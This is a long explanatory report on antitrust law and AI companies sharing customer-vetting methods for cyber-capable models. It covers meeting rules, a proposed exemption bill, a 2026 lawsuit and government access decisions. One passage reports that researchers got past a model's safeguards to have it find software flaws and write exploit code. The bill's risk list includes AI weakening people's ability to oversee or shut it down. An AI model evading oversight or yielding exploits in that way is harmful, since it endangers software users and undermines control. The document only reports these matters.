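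Sharing names has a helpful precedent. In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement makers told each other which builders had ordered more cement than their contracts called for and which customers were late in paying. The Supreme Court found this lawful because the information helped the makers protect themselves from fraud and they had not agreed on how to treat those customers. A company that passed on proof of a forged certificate could make a similar argument.

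The argument is weaker for a bare list of refusals, which would include some honest firms. If the other four companies each wrongly refuse 9% of honest applicants, as Larch's developer did, and review them independently, all four would refuse the same honest firm only about once in 15,000 cases. If all four refuse it after seeing the list, the firm's lawyer will say this wasn't a coincidence. The companies could reply that the firm looked doubtful to everyone, but they would need records of separate reviews to prove it.

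Several precautions would make that reply more believable. The notice could describe the evidence and leave out the verdict. A third party could hold the notices and release one only when the same firm applies elsewhere. The firm could see the evidence against it and correct mistakes. Each company could also count how often it approved a firm despite a notice, since any such approvals would be good evidence that the notices aren't binding.

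Once the companies agree to refuse the same applicants, a court no longer has to infer an agreement from their conduct. It would ask how much of the market they control, whether the refused firms have alternatives, and whether each company could have protected itself alone. The last question could count against the companies, because each can already check a certificate and refuse a forger without the others promising to do the same. An appeals process would make the agreement fairer to applicants but would not make it lawful. However, the companies can all refuse someone the law forbids them to serve, such as a person under sanctions, because each is obeying the law.

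Agreeing to delay a release until everyone has fixed their vetting is the most dangerous choice, because it directly limits output. Felstead examined a similar idea from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who proposed that developers pause work when any of their models shows dangerous capabilities. The legal risk depends on how the pause comes about:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, perhaps under public pressure. Without an agreement, this raises little concern.
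- The developers sign a contract to pause together. A court could well treat this as an output limit and condemn it outright.
- Each developer promises a shared auditor that it will pause if any developer's model fails a test. This still ties one company's output to another's test result, although an independent auditor and objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason.
- A law requires the pause. Developers that comply don't violate antitrust law.

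The same applies to delaying the release of Larch. Its developer can postpone the launch because its own reviewers keep missing forgeries, but it shouldn't ask its competitors whether they will wait too.

### Rules for the meetings

The exchange can turn most of this into rules that staff can follow without legal training:

1. An antitrust lawyer approves the agenda and attends the meetings. The lawyer stops any discussion that leaves the agenda, and the minutes record the interruption.
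2. Nobody discusses prices, discounts, launch dates, capacity, new tiers or which customers a company plans to accept.
3. A third party collects any figures and returns only combined results for past periods.
4. Nobody votes on access rules, recommends a date for adopting one, or promises to follow another company's decision.
5. Each company decides afterwards what to change, and records who decided and why.

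The fifth rule probably protects the companies most. Having a lawyer present or using a neutral operator doesn't make an unlawful agreement lawful. If the operator tells each company what the others plan to do and they all act on it, a court may find that the companies used the operator to reach an agreement.

The DOJ and FTC's 1996 policy statements on health care are a useful starting point for the third rule. Under them, the agencies would normally leave a survey of prices or wages alone if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed, and none accounted for more than 25% of any figure. The agencies withdrew the statements in 2023, so meeting these conditions no longer protects anyone, but the conditions are still sensible. Five AI companies could meet the last one by averaging their error rates with equal weight, so that each accounted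 for 20% of the result. If they pooled their applications instead, one large company could easily account for 40%.

The lawyer could keep the records useful by explaining each removal and suggesting a substitute, such as last year's error rate instead of this month's.

### US guidance since 2024

For 24 years, companies could consult the DOJ and FTC's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, issued in April 2000, to see how the agencies would analyse joint projects. The agencies would apply the rule of reason even to a normally forbidden type of restriction if it was reasonably necessary to a project that made the participants more efficient. A vetting exchange might have relied on this to limit how members use each other's information, since few members would contribute without such a limit.

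The guidelines also had "safety zones", a form of safe harbour, which is a rule stating in advance that a defined kind of conduct will not be treated as unlawful. One covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. Another covered research projects with at least three independent rivals. Felstead doubts that these limits would have helped frontier companies. The leading developers would probably exceed 20% together, and if most of them joined one research project, fewer than three rivals might remain. Being outside a safety zone didn't make a collaboration unlawful, but its members had to rely on the general analysis.

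The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to Winston & Strawn's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments*, the agencies reasoned that such documents did not adequately reflect modern business, methods of analysis and recent case law. They offered no replacement and told businesses to consult the statutes and court decisions. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented.

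Ferguson now chairs the FTC. On 23 February 2026, the two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and he said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". The FTC asked which topics needed attention. Its examples included information sharing, algorithmic pricing and conditional dealing with competitors, but not AI safety. The Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026) extended the comment deadline from 24 April to 21 May.

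The agencies were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and they don't appear to have published a draft since. In September, a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, as Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported. Companies are therefore invited to explain their plans, but enforcers haven't given them a written answer they can rely on.

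Without the guidelines, the agencies are harder to predict, but the Sherman Act hasn't changed. The guidelines never bound the courts or private plaintiffs. The agencies could also address AI safety separately, as they did for cybersecurity information in a 2014 policy statement. The law firm Pillsbury gives a joint statement on collaboration during the COVID-19 pandemic as another example.

### Asking the Justice Department first

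Without waiting for general guidance, companies can describe a planned collaboration to the DOJ and request a business review letter. In the letter, the department states that it has no present intention to sue, declines to state its intentions, or says it will sue if the companies go ahead.

Several of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's experts recommended this route, and one added that the answers would need to be prompt. Even a favourable letter states only a present intention, so the department can change its mind, and it doesn't stop a state or a private plaintiff from suing. Felstead wrote in 2025 that frontier companies did not seem to have tried the procedure. One possible reason is that a refusal to answer would leave them more worried than before.

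The members of a vetting exchange could improve their chances by making a narrow request. It could cover comparing past methods and combined error rates for security firms, with the meeting rules attached, and state that members make no promises about whom to serve. They should leave sharing names for a later request, so that the harder question doesn't delay the easier one. They also need to apply before the exchange begins, because the department reviews only proposed conduct. The department normally publishes the request and its answer, so the request should describe the exchange without revealing how any company detects forgeries.

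The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to apply the rule of reason when companies carry out a qualifying joint venture under a contract, instead of condemning the venture outright. If the companies also notify the DOJ and FTC, plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses, so the million subscribers in the earlier example would receive $20 million instead of $60 million. Companies that successfully defend such a case may be able to recover their legal fees.

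The Act's broad definition of a joint venture includes systematic study of observable facts, testing, and the collection and exchange of research information. A written agreement to measure how often reviewers miss forged certificates could plausibly qualify, particularly if the companies ran an experiment with test applications. Informal conversations probably wouldn't, because the protection applies only to making or carrying out a contract.

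The Act's exclusions are a bigger problem for access decisions. The Act doesn't cover agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of a product, or that divide a market. It also excludes exchanges of information about prices, sales, marketing or distribution unless the venture reasonably requires them. Vetting is part of how companies distribute their restricted models, so members would have to explain why they need each piece of information for their research. The Act would not cover an agreement to refuse the same applicants or delay a release.

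The Act also protects organisations that develop standards. This could help the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, if it follows the open procedures the Act requires. The protection doesn't cover the companies taking part, so they would still need their own precautions.

Companies that exchange information about attacks may also be able to rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts exchanges of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law when their purpose is cybersecurity. The technical traces of a stolen account might qualify, but a general comparison of vetting methods fits the exemption poorly. Congress set the Act to expire in September 2025 and has since passed extensions, so companies should check that it is in force before relying on it.

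In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a practising lawyer, argues that existing legal routes give AI companies more room for joint safety work than the public debate over a waiver suggests. That seems right for sharing good practice, but it is much less clear for agreements about customers or release dates, which these routes mostly do not protect.

### The European Union's rules

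An exchange held in California can still fall under EU law if it affects competition in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

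The Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation agreements explain how it applies Article 101 to competitors. Some restrictions, called restrictions "by object", are harmful enough by their nature that the Commission doesn't have to prove their effects. These include fixing prices, limiting output and dividing up customers. For other agreements, the Commission examines the actual or likely effects on the market.

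The guidelines are particularly strict about sharing information. An infringement can occur even if only one company reveals its future plans, at a single meeting. The Commission presumes that competitors who heard the plans and stayed in the market took them into account. If someone from another company mentions that Larch's main rival will open a new tier in March, the other members should object immediately, have the objection recorded, and tell their lawyers. The guidelines also describe protections, such as restricting sensitive data to a small "clean team" that has no part in commercial decisions.

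Article 101 has an exception for agreements that do more good than harm, provided they meet four conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must be indispensable to achieving that benefit, and they must not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. Better vetting could satisfy the first two conditions. A joint refusal would have trouble meeting the third, because companies can share evidence of forgery and still make separate decisions.

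The Commission has also exempted some groups of agreements in advance. Its Regulation 2023/1066, on research and development, states that cooperation is most likely to promote progress when the parties contribute complementary skills or assets. For competitors, the exemption generally applies only up to a combined market share of 25%, and it doesn't cover agreements that limit output or sales. The largest developers might together exceed that share. This wouldn't make their agreement illegal, but they would have to assess its legality themselves.

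A published vetting standard might be easier to defend. Under the guidelines, a standard-setting agreement normally falls outside Article 101 if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and outsiders can obtain the standard on fair terms. An exchange that published its checking methods for general use could meet these conditions, although it would have to leave out details that would help forgers. If a question is new and unresolved, companies can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter.

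European officials may not readily accept that less competition makes AI safer. According to the headline of the September Law360 report, the EU's antitrust chief believes that competition between AI companies mitigates risk.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They allege that the companies violated section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this makes the subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini nationwide, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

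The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests almost entirely on public statements. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slower progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. The complaint treats the essay as an offer and the responses as acceptance. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint also doesn't allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

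The plaintiffs also use the companies' legal caution against them. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman then said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. The plaintiffs present the request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent. This argument is worrying for anyone setting up an exchange, because asking whether a plan is lawful is normally responsible.

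The plaintiffs still have to show an agreement. Executives can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything, much like the voluntary pause that Felstead thought raised little concern. Companies may also jointly ask the government for regulation, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to that. According to Stan, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. His statement may help the plaintiffs more than the friendly replies do because it shows private contact, but they would still have to connect that contact to a commitment to slow down.

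No court appears to have ruled on these questions by early December 2026. Even a win for the plaintiffs wouldn't make it unlawful to compare vetting methods, since the alleged agreement concerns the pace of development. But the complaint shows how a plaintiff could use an exchange's own publicity against it. If five companies announced that they were "united in keeping unverified users out", a rejected applicant could quote the sentence as evidence of a boycott. It would be safer to say "We compare ways to detect forged documents, and each company makes its own access decisions", provided the companies' records show this to be true.

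## The dispute over an antitrust exemption

Some companies and lawmakers want Congress to exempt safety cooperation between AI companies from antitrust law. On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, two Democrats and two Republicans, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105 and H.R. 9914). The bill would protect companies that exchange information about certain AI risks or agree to hold back AI systems because of those risks. Most of the dispute concerns agreements to hold systems back, and companies that only compare vetting methods need much less legal protection.

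### What the bill would allow

The exemption applies to six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or a company that one of them controls, steals, distils or deploys AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health.
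- AI substantially weakens people's ability to oversee it, restrict access to it or shut it down.
- AI improves itself, or helps to improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms.
- AI is open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

Larch, which finds flaws in software, would probably fall under the second and sixth of these. But the bill doesn't define an offensive cyber weapon, so Larch's developer would have to argue that Larch can help make one. Spam and ordinary fraud would not count, however common they were.

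An information clause in the bill lets two or more "non-Federal entities", which include companies of any size and outside evaluators, exchange information or assistance relating to a covered risk. Assistance includes software, data and staff. The participants must act in good faith and exclusively to deal with the risk, although the bill allows an "insubstantial" amount of other purposes. A company that receives information must also have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses of it. The clause does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price or cost information.

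A separate restriction clause lets companies agree to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training or testing of AI, again only to reduce covered risks. Limiting "use" seems to cover decisions about access. For example, five developers could agree not to offer models like Larch to security firms whose identity they haven't verified. They would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. The bill requires no approval or waiting period, so they could start as soon as they had sent the notice.

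The bill's ban on boycotts applies only to the information clause, so companies could try to defend a joint refusal to serve certain customers as a restriction on use. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) says the bill explicitly prohibits boycotts, and *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, lists them among the things that stay illegal, but neither mentions this limit.

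The restriction clause is also not limited to restrictions on companies' own models. Several developers and cloud companies might agree not to host a competitor's model and then claim the exemption. They would have to prove that security was their only substantial purpose, which would be difficult when they also stood to gain sales. Congress could remove the doubt by applying the boycott ban to both clauses and limiting the restriction clause to the participants' own systems.

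### Lawsuits and injunctions

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so companies have to raise and prove it. Suppose a penetration-testing firm sues the five developers after they all refuse it access. The developers would have to show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of reducing a covered risk. That would probably take internal records and testimony, and by then they would have spent a lot on the case. Lawyers who worry that their clients will be sued, even if they would win, might still advise against cooperating.

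The rejected firm might never see the developers' notice to the Justice Department. The bill exempts notices from public disclosure and allows the department to use them only to seek an injunction, a court order to stop the conduct. The disclosure exemption protects details of a dangerous capability, but it also hides the terms of an agreement from the people the agreement excludes.

The Attorney General could obtain an injunction against conduct that violates antitrust law if the companies failed to prove their purpose. Even if they proved it, the Attorney General could obtain one by showing that their agreement was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. Showing only that it harmed competition would not be enough. An agreement that shut out thousands of honest security researchers might increase the risks overall, because attackers could exploit flaws that those researchers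 would have fixed.

### The June amendment and the 2015 law

Latta had proposed a similar exemption on 18 June in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would amend the House's draft of the annual defence bill. Both proposals build on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

| | 2015 cybersecurity law | Latta's June amendment | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies may exchange | Cyber threat indicators, defensive measures and related assistance | Information and assistance on covered AI risks | Information and assistance on covered AI risks |
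| Joint delays or limits | Not covered | Covers exchanges of information to coordinate them | Covers the agreements themselves |
| Notice before a joint delay or limit | Not applicable | To the Attorney General and the FTC | To the Justice Department's antitrust chief |
| Who may seek an injunction | No separate rule | The Attorney General or the FTC | The Attorney General |
| Grounds for an injunction against a violation | No separate rule | Either agency determines that the companies are acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition | The companies can't prove their purpose, or the Attorney General shows that the covered risks would probably rise |
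| Information that the exemption leaves out | Prices, costs, customer lists and future competitive plans | Prices and costs | Prices and costs |

Under the June version, an agency could remove the companies' protection by determining that they were unreasonably harming competition, even if their motives were good. This gave the government more control, but companies couldn't be sure that the protection would last. The July bill gives them more certainty by dropping the FTC's role and the competition test.

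The 2015 law expressly gives no protection to exchanges of customer lists or competitive plans, but the July bill's narrower list of exclusions doesn't mention them. A company could therefore try to justify sharing a list of customers it suspected of reselling access, as long as the exchange didn't turn into a boycott.

### Would sharing vetting methods qualify?

Some of the bill's supporters expect it to cover more than warnings about attacks. In the sponsors' announcement, Google's John Connell mentioned collaboration on standards and benchmarks, and Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute mentioned security best practices. The bill uses none of these terms. It would exempt an exchange only if the exchange related to a covered risk and the companies' purpose was almost entirely to reduce that risk.

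No court has interpreted the bill, but it would probably apply to items from the invented Larch exchange as follows.

| What the companies exchange or agree | Would the bill protect it? |
|---|---|
| Ways to spot forged testing certificates | Probably, if the model could help make an offensive cyber weapon |
| Signs that a customer is reselling or sharing a login | Probably, if the unauthorised access creates a covered risk |
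| Ways to approve honest customers faster | Probably not, because much of the purpose is commercial |
| Staff hours and cost per application | Probably not, because the bill excludes cost information |
| Vetting for a model with no dangerous abilities | No |
| Names of refused applicants | Unclear, because a court might see a boycott |
| A joint rule against serving unverified firms | Possibly, after notice to the Justice Department |

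The useful records described earlier would only partly qualify for the exemption. Each has a line for costs, which companies would have to remove or state only in very general terms. The records also cover wrongful refusals, which companies want to reduce partly to win customers. The companies could argue that giving more defenders access reduces cyber risk, but they would have trouble proving that sales were an insubstantial motive.

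An exchange wouldn't be unlawful just because it fell outside the exemption, and the meeting rules described earlier would still keep its legal risk low. Companies would also need those rules for Europe, because Congress can't exempt anyone from EU competition law.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

Congress passes a defence bill every year, so lawmakers often try to attach other measures to it. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in that year's bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). By September, when Gold reported this, the argument in Washington over AI safety had made the effort more important.

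The House's text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated 8 December. At that point the bill still had to pass both chambers and go to the president, so any exemption in it was not yet law. The separate July bill doesn't appear to have passed either chamber. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A company planning an exchange this winter should assume it has no special protection until an exemption becomes law.

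Even the 2015 law could lapse again. It had already lapsed several times in two years and was due to expire on 11 December unless Congress acted, according to *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026). A House spending bill would fund the government until 19 March and also extend the law. Banks, utilities and other industries want it renewed until 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

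An AI exemption with such short extensions would be a poor basis for a standing exchange, because members might have to stop sharing every few months. The July bill has no expiry date, but it takes its definition of "antitrust laws" from the 2015 law. Congress could write the definition out in full to avoid an argument about what happens if that law lapses.

### The case for an exemption

Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, blame much of the silence between companies on cautious in-house lawyers. A researcher who finds a flaw that may affect a competitor's model needs to call the competitor quickly. But the legal risk depends on the facts of each case, so a lawyer has to review the call first, and a busy researcher may give up. Small companies have even less money and time for such reviews. Schnabel and Crane report that employees of leading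 developers often give this explanation off the record.

Schnabel and Crane also cite the Forum's director, Meserole, who told Congress that antitrust concerns had made the Forum's members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it. This is fairly specific evidence that the law discourages cooperation. However, it comes from an organisation whose members would benefit from an exemption, and companies have other reasons to keep quiet. Schnabel and Crane acknowledge that rivalry may also play a part. They disclose that their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, gave the sponsors input on the bill.

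Schnabel and Crane welcome guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC but consider it insufficient, because it wouldn't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. They cite cybersecurity as a precedent. The agencies announced in 2014 that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, but companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed the 2015 law 20 months after the announcement. Schnabel and Crane concede that this law may not have greatly changed what was legal, but they think it helped by making the limits clear.

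Schnabel and Crane argue for joint restrictions because one company can do little to prevent distillation by restricting access to its model unless the other companies do the same. If several US companies have equally capable models and one offers its model only to trusted partners, Chinese developers can distil another company's model instead. Schnabel and Crane think a coordinated limited release might need the exemption because it could look like an illegal limit on output.

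The benefit would probably be temporary. Schnabel and Crane cite an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that, by mid-2026, models with public weights were only four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities. A joint restriction might lengthen that gap, but it couldn't stop developers outside the agreement from making progress on their own.

Google, several trade associations, AI safety groups and conservative think tanks support the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, argued in the announcement that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, they "lose the excuse for staying silent". If the companies still shared little after getting an exemption, rivalry would be a more likely cause than the legal risk they cite.

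In September, Amodei requested a narrow antitrust waiver. Anthropic had already raised the possibility of a coordinated pause that outsiders could verify, and in June Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) had warned that antitrust law might prevent one.

### The case against

The cooperation described earlier went ahead without an exemption, which gives some support to Altman's view that OpenAI needn't wait for one. But none of that cooperation required the companies to limit what they sold. The *Buist* lawsuit, filed six days after Amodei's essay, also shows that even public support for a slowdown can lead to litigation.

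The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", an attempt to protect themselves from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 described the request, which companies had taken to both Congress and regulators, as seeking a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, whereas Amodei had called his waiver narrow. Someone could reasonably support a waiver for conversations and oppose one for a joint slowdown. Schnabel and Crane note that the administration itself had promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation.

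Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. The companies' motives are hard to establish, and they matter less than what an exemption would allow. A self-interested company could share a method that makes everybody safer, and even a rule written sincerely could happen to suit the company that wrote it.

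### Guidance instead of a new law

Most of the antitrust experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. Their reasons varied. One expert thought a standard-setting organisation might work within existing law. Another preferred regulation that sets rules for AI developers in advance, and didn't trust the developers' incentives. A third warned that Congress might pass a law that new technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance.

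That flexibility is a drawback for a company deciding whether to join an exchange, as the agencies showed when they withdrew their general guidelines in 2024. At least one panellist was open to an exemption, fearing that explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance would be a slippery slope.

The Chamber asked only about slowing or coordinating releases, so its results are good evidence of scepticism about the restriction clause but weaker evidence of the panel's likely view of the information clause. Congress could pass the information clause alone, which would help with urgent warnings and some vetting methods without approving joint limits on access.

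Guidance may be enough for ordinary practice sharing. It could confirm that companies may compare past vetting methods and combined error rates as long as each makes its own decisions. Private plaintiffs could still sue, but they would have little basis for a claim if the companies had not agreed to refuse them access.

### Could shared standards protect the largest companies?

The "moat" charge is about a real problem, even if it is unfair to particular companies. The largest developers are likely to have written most of any shared standard, and once customers, insurers or governments expect companies to follow it, it is harder to ignore than a shared method.

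A shared standard could hurt small developers, for example by raising their costs. Suppose it requires identity checks, trained reviewers and constant monitoring, which together cost at least $2 million a year. That minimum is 0.02% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $20 million. The small company might have to raise its prices or stop offering the restricted model, even if its few customers were easy to check by hand.

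The standard could also favour established customers. If every developer required a testing accreditation, a new security firm without one would have to compete against accredited firms that had access to better models. It might then lose the contracts it needed to build a record and earn the accreditation. Anthropic's current rules partly avoid this by letting smaller firms submit other evidence, but a shared standard might not keep that option.

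Developers that publish their weights would have the most trouble with a standard that required them to vet or monitor users, because they can't do either and would be excluded completely. Excluding a model with no dangerous abilities would do harm without any benefit, but if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, excluding public weights might be the purpose of the standard, because users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. The standard should therefore depend on what a model can do, and a developer that publishes weights should be able to qualify by showing that even a fine-tuned version lacks the dangerous ability.

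Supporters of cooperation argue that open membership would let small developers learn the methods and object to rules that don't suit them, though it wouldn't pay for their reviewers. They also argue that published criteria would let a rejected firm or a competitor challenge requirements that have little to do with security.

A shared checking service would reduce costs more. If ten small developers split the $2 million equally, each would pay $200,000, or 1% of revenue in the example. The service should report only facts, such as whether a certificate is genuine, and leave each developer to decide whom to accept. If the service made that decision, one mistaken refusal would deny a firm access to all ten developers' models.

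Schnabel and Crane also argue that the bill would help smaller developers, who currently have more limited options for cooperating than Forum members do. Few start-ups could afford the legal work that went into the Forum's agreement, so legal uncertainty can protect large companies too. This is a good argument for clear rules on exchanging information, but it doesn't justify letting the same companies restrict access together.

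If joint restrictions are necessary, a public authority could set them instead. Narechania and Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that a small, entrenched group of companies controls the technology on which AI applications depend, and that rules set in advance would probably work better than antitrust enforcement afterwards. If the law required vetting, companies wouldn't have to agree on a requirement among themselves, and small developers could comment on a draft. But large companies can also influence regulators. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner accuses Anthropic of wanting federal regulation as a "protective moat", much the same charge the administration made against the exemption. The authority should therefore publish what it expects the rule to cost a small developer and explain why a cheaper check wouldn't work.

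## When a government decides who gets access

Larch's developer might finish vetting its security firms and then learn that officials want a different list. A government can help companies learn from one another, for instance by collecting and sharing methods that work. It can also make the access decisions itself, which leaves the companies little to compare. In 2026, the US government took on several roles between these two, and it still has not published the rules it follows.

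### The June executive order

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

The first was a classified process for testing how good AI models are at cyber operations. A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Only cyber abilities count, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

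The second was a voluntary framework that would let a developer do three things:

- ask whether a model it is developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the first outside partners receive the model, so the public could wait much longer. If Larch's developer planned to give security firms access on 1 October, the government could have the model from 1 September, and everyone else might get it in November. News reports, including AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity* (2026), often describe the 30 days instead as a review before public release.

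The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. An analysis in Just Security argued that the order couldn't lawfully have created such a scheme, because it invoked no statute that would allow one. The order also gives nobody rights they can enforce against the government. It doesn't define "trusted partner", set criteria for choosing one, or mention appeals.

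These gaps worried even some people who liked the order. Londoño, of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, told PBS that the order was a step in the right direction, but that giving the NSA's director so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic.

### From a ban to approved customers

Ten days after the order, the government used a different power against Anthropic. The company had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners on 9 June. On 12 June, it received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check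 users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University who reviewed an analysis of the research, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the ban. Anthropic had an obvious interest in concluding that the ban was unfounded, and the government may have had evidence that it didn't share.

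The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called the export rules a strained fit. Someone who can use a model has only potential access to answers it hasn't yet generated, and the Commerce Department's export office has said that potential access doesn't count as a release. The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its control list, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

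On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. The same day, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group. AsiaOne reported that the group consisted of roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI hadn't named, and The Next Web (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that officials were approving them one by one. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described the government's role more mildly, stating that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. Quartz (2026) noted that a government-curated list went beyond the review described in the order.

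OpenAI complied, but wrote that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. It also wrote that cooperating was the best way to get a wider release within weeks.

The government lifted the export controls fairly quickly, on 30 June, after what Bove (2026) called a standoff in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. OpenAI received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. Both companies have since released newer models, but officials are still involved in some decisions, such as those on Anthropic's Specialized Access tier.

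### The clearinghouse and the unpublished framework

The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, according to Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm. Gold Eagle coordinates the search for flaws so that organisations don't duplicate work, checks that reported flaws are real, and decides which ones need patches first. The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses* reported that officials planned to use Mythos and other models, and thought a shared review was necessary because AI was finding so many flaws.

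On 17 July, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and Daybreak needed government approval. Quartz (2026) cited a person familiar with the plans who said Gold Eagle would become the central body making these choices. The White House denied that it approved AI releases and said that participation was voluntary.

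The order partly supports this denial, since it gives the clearinghouse no role in selecting partners. The White House's launch announcement (2026) doesn't give it one either. CNBC's source may have confused Gold Eagle with the separate framework for reviewing models, or described a plan that the administration hadn't announced. But the denial is hard to accept in full, because the order does invite the government to help choose partners, and officials had reportedly approved OpenAI's customers three weeks earlier.

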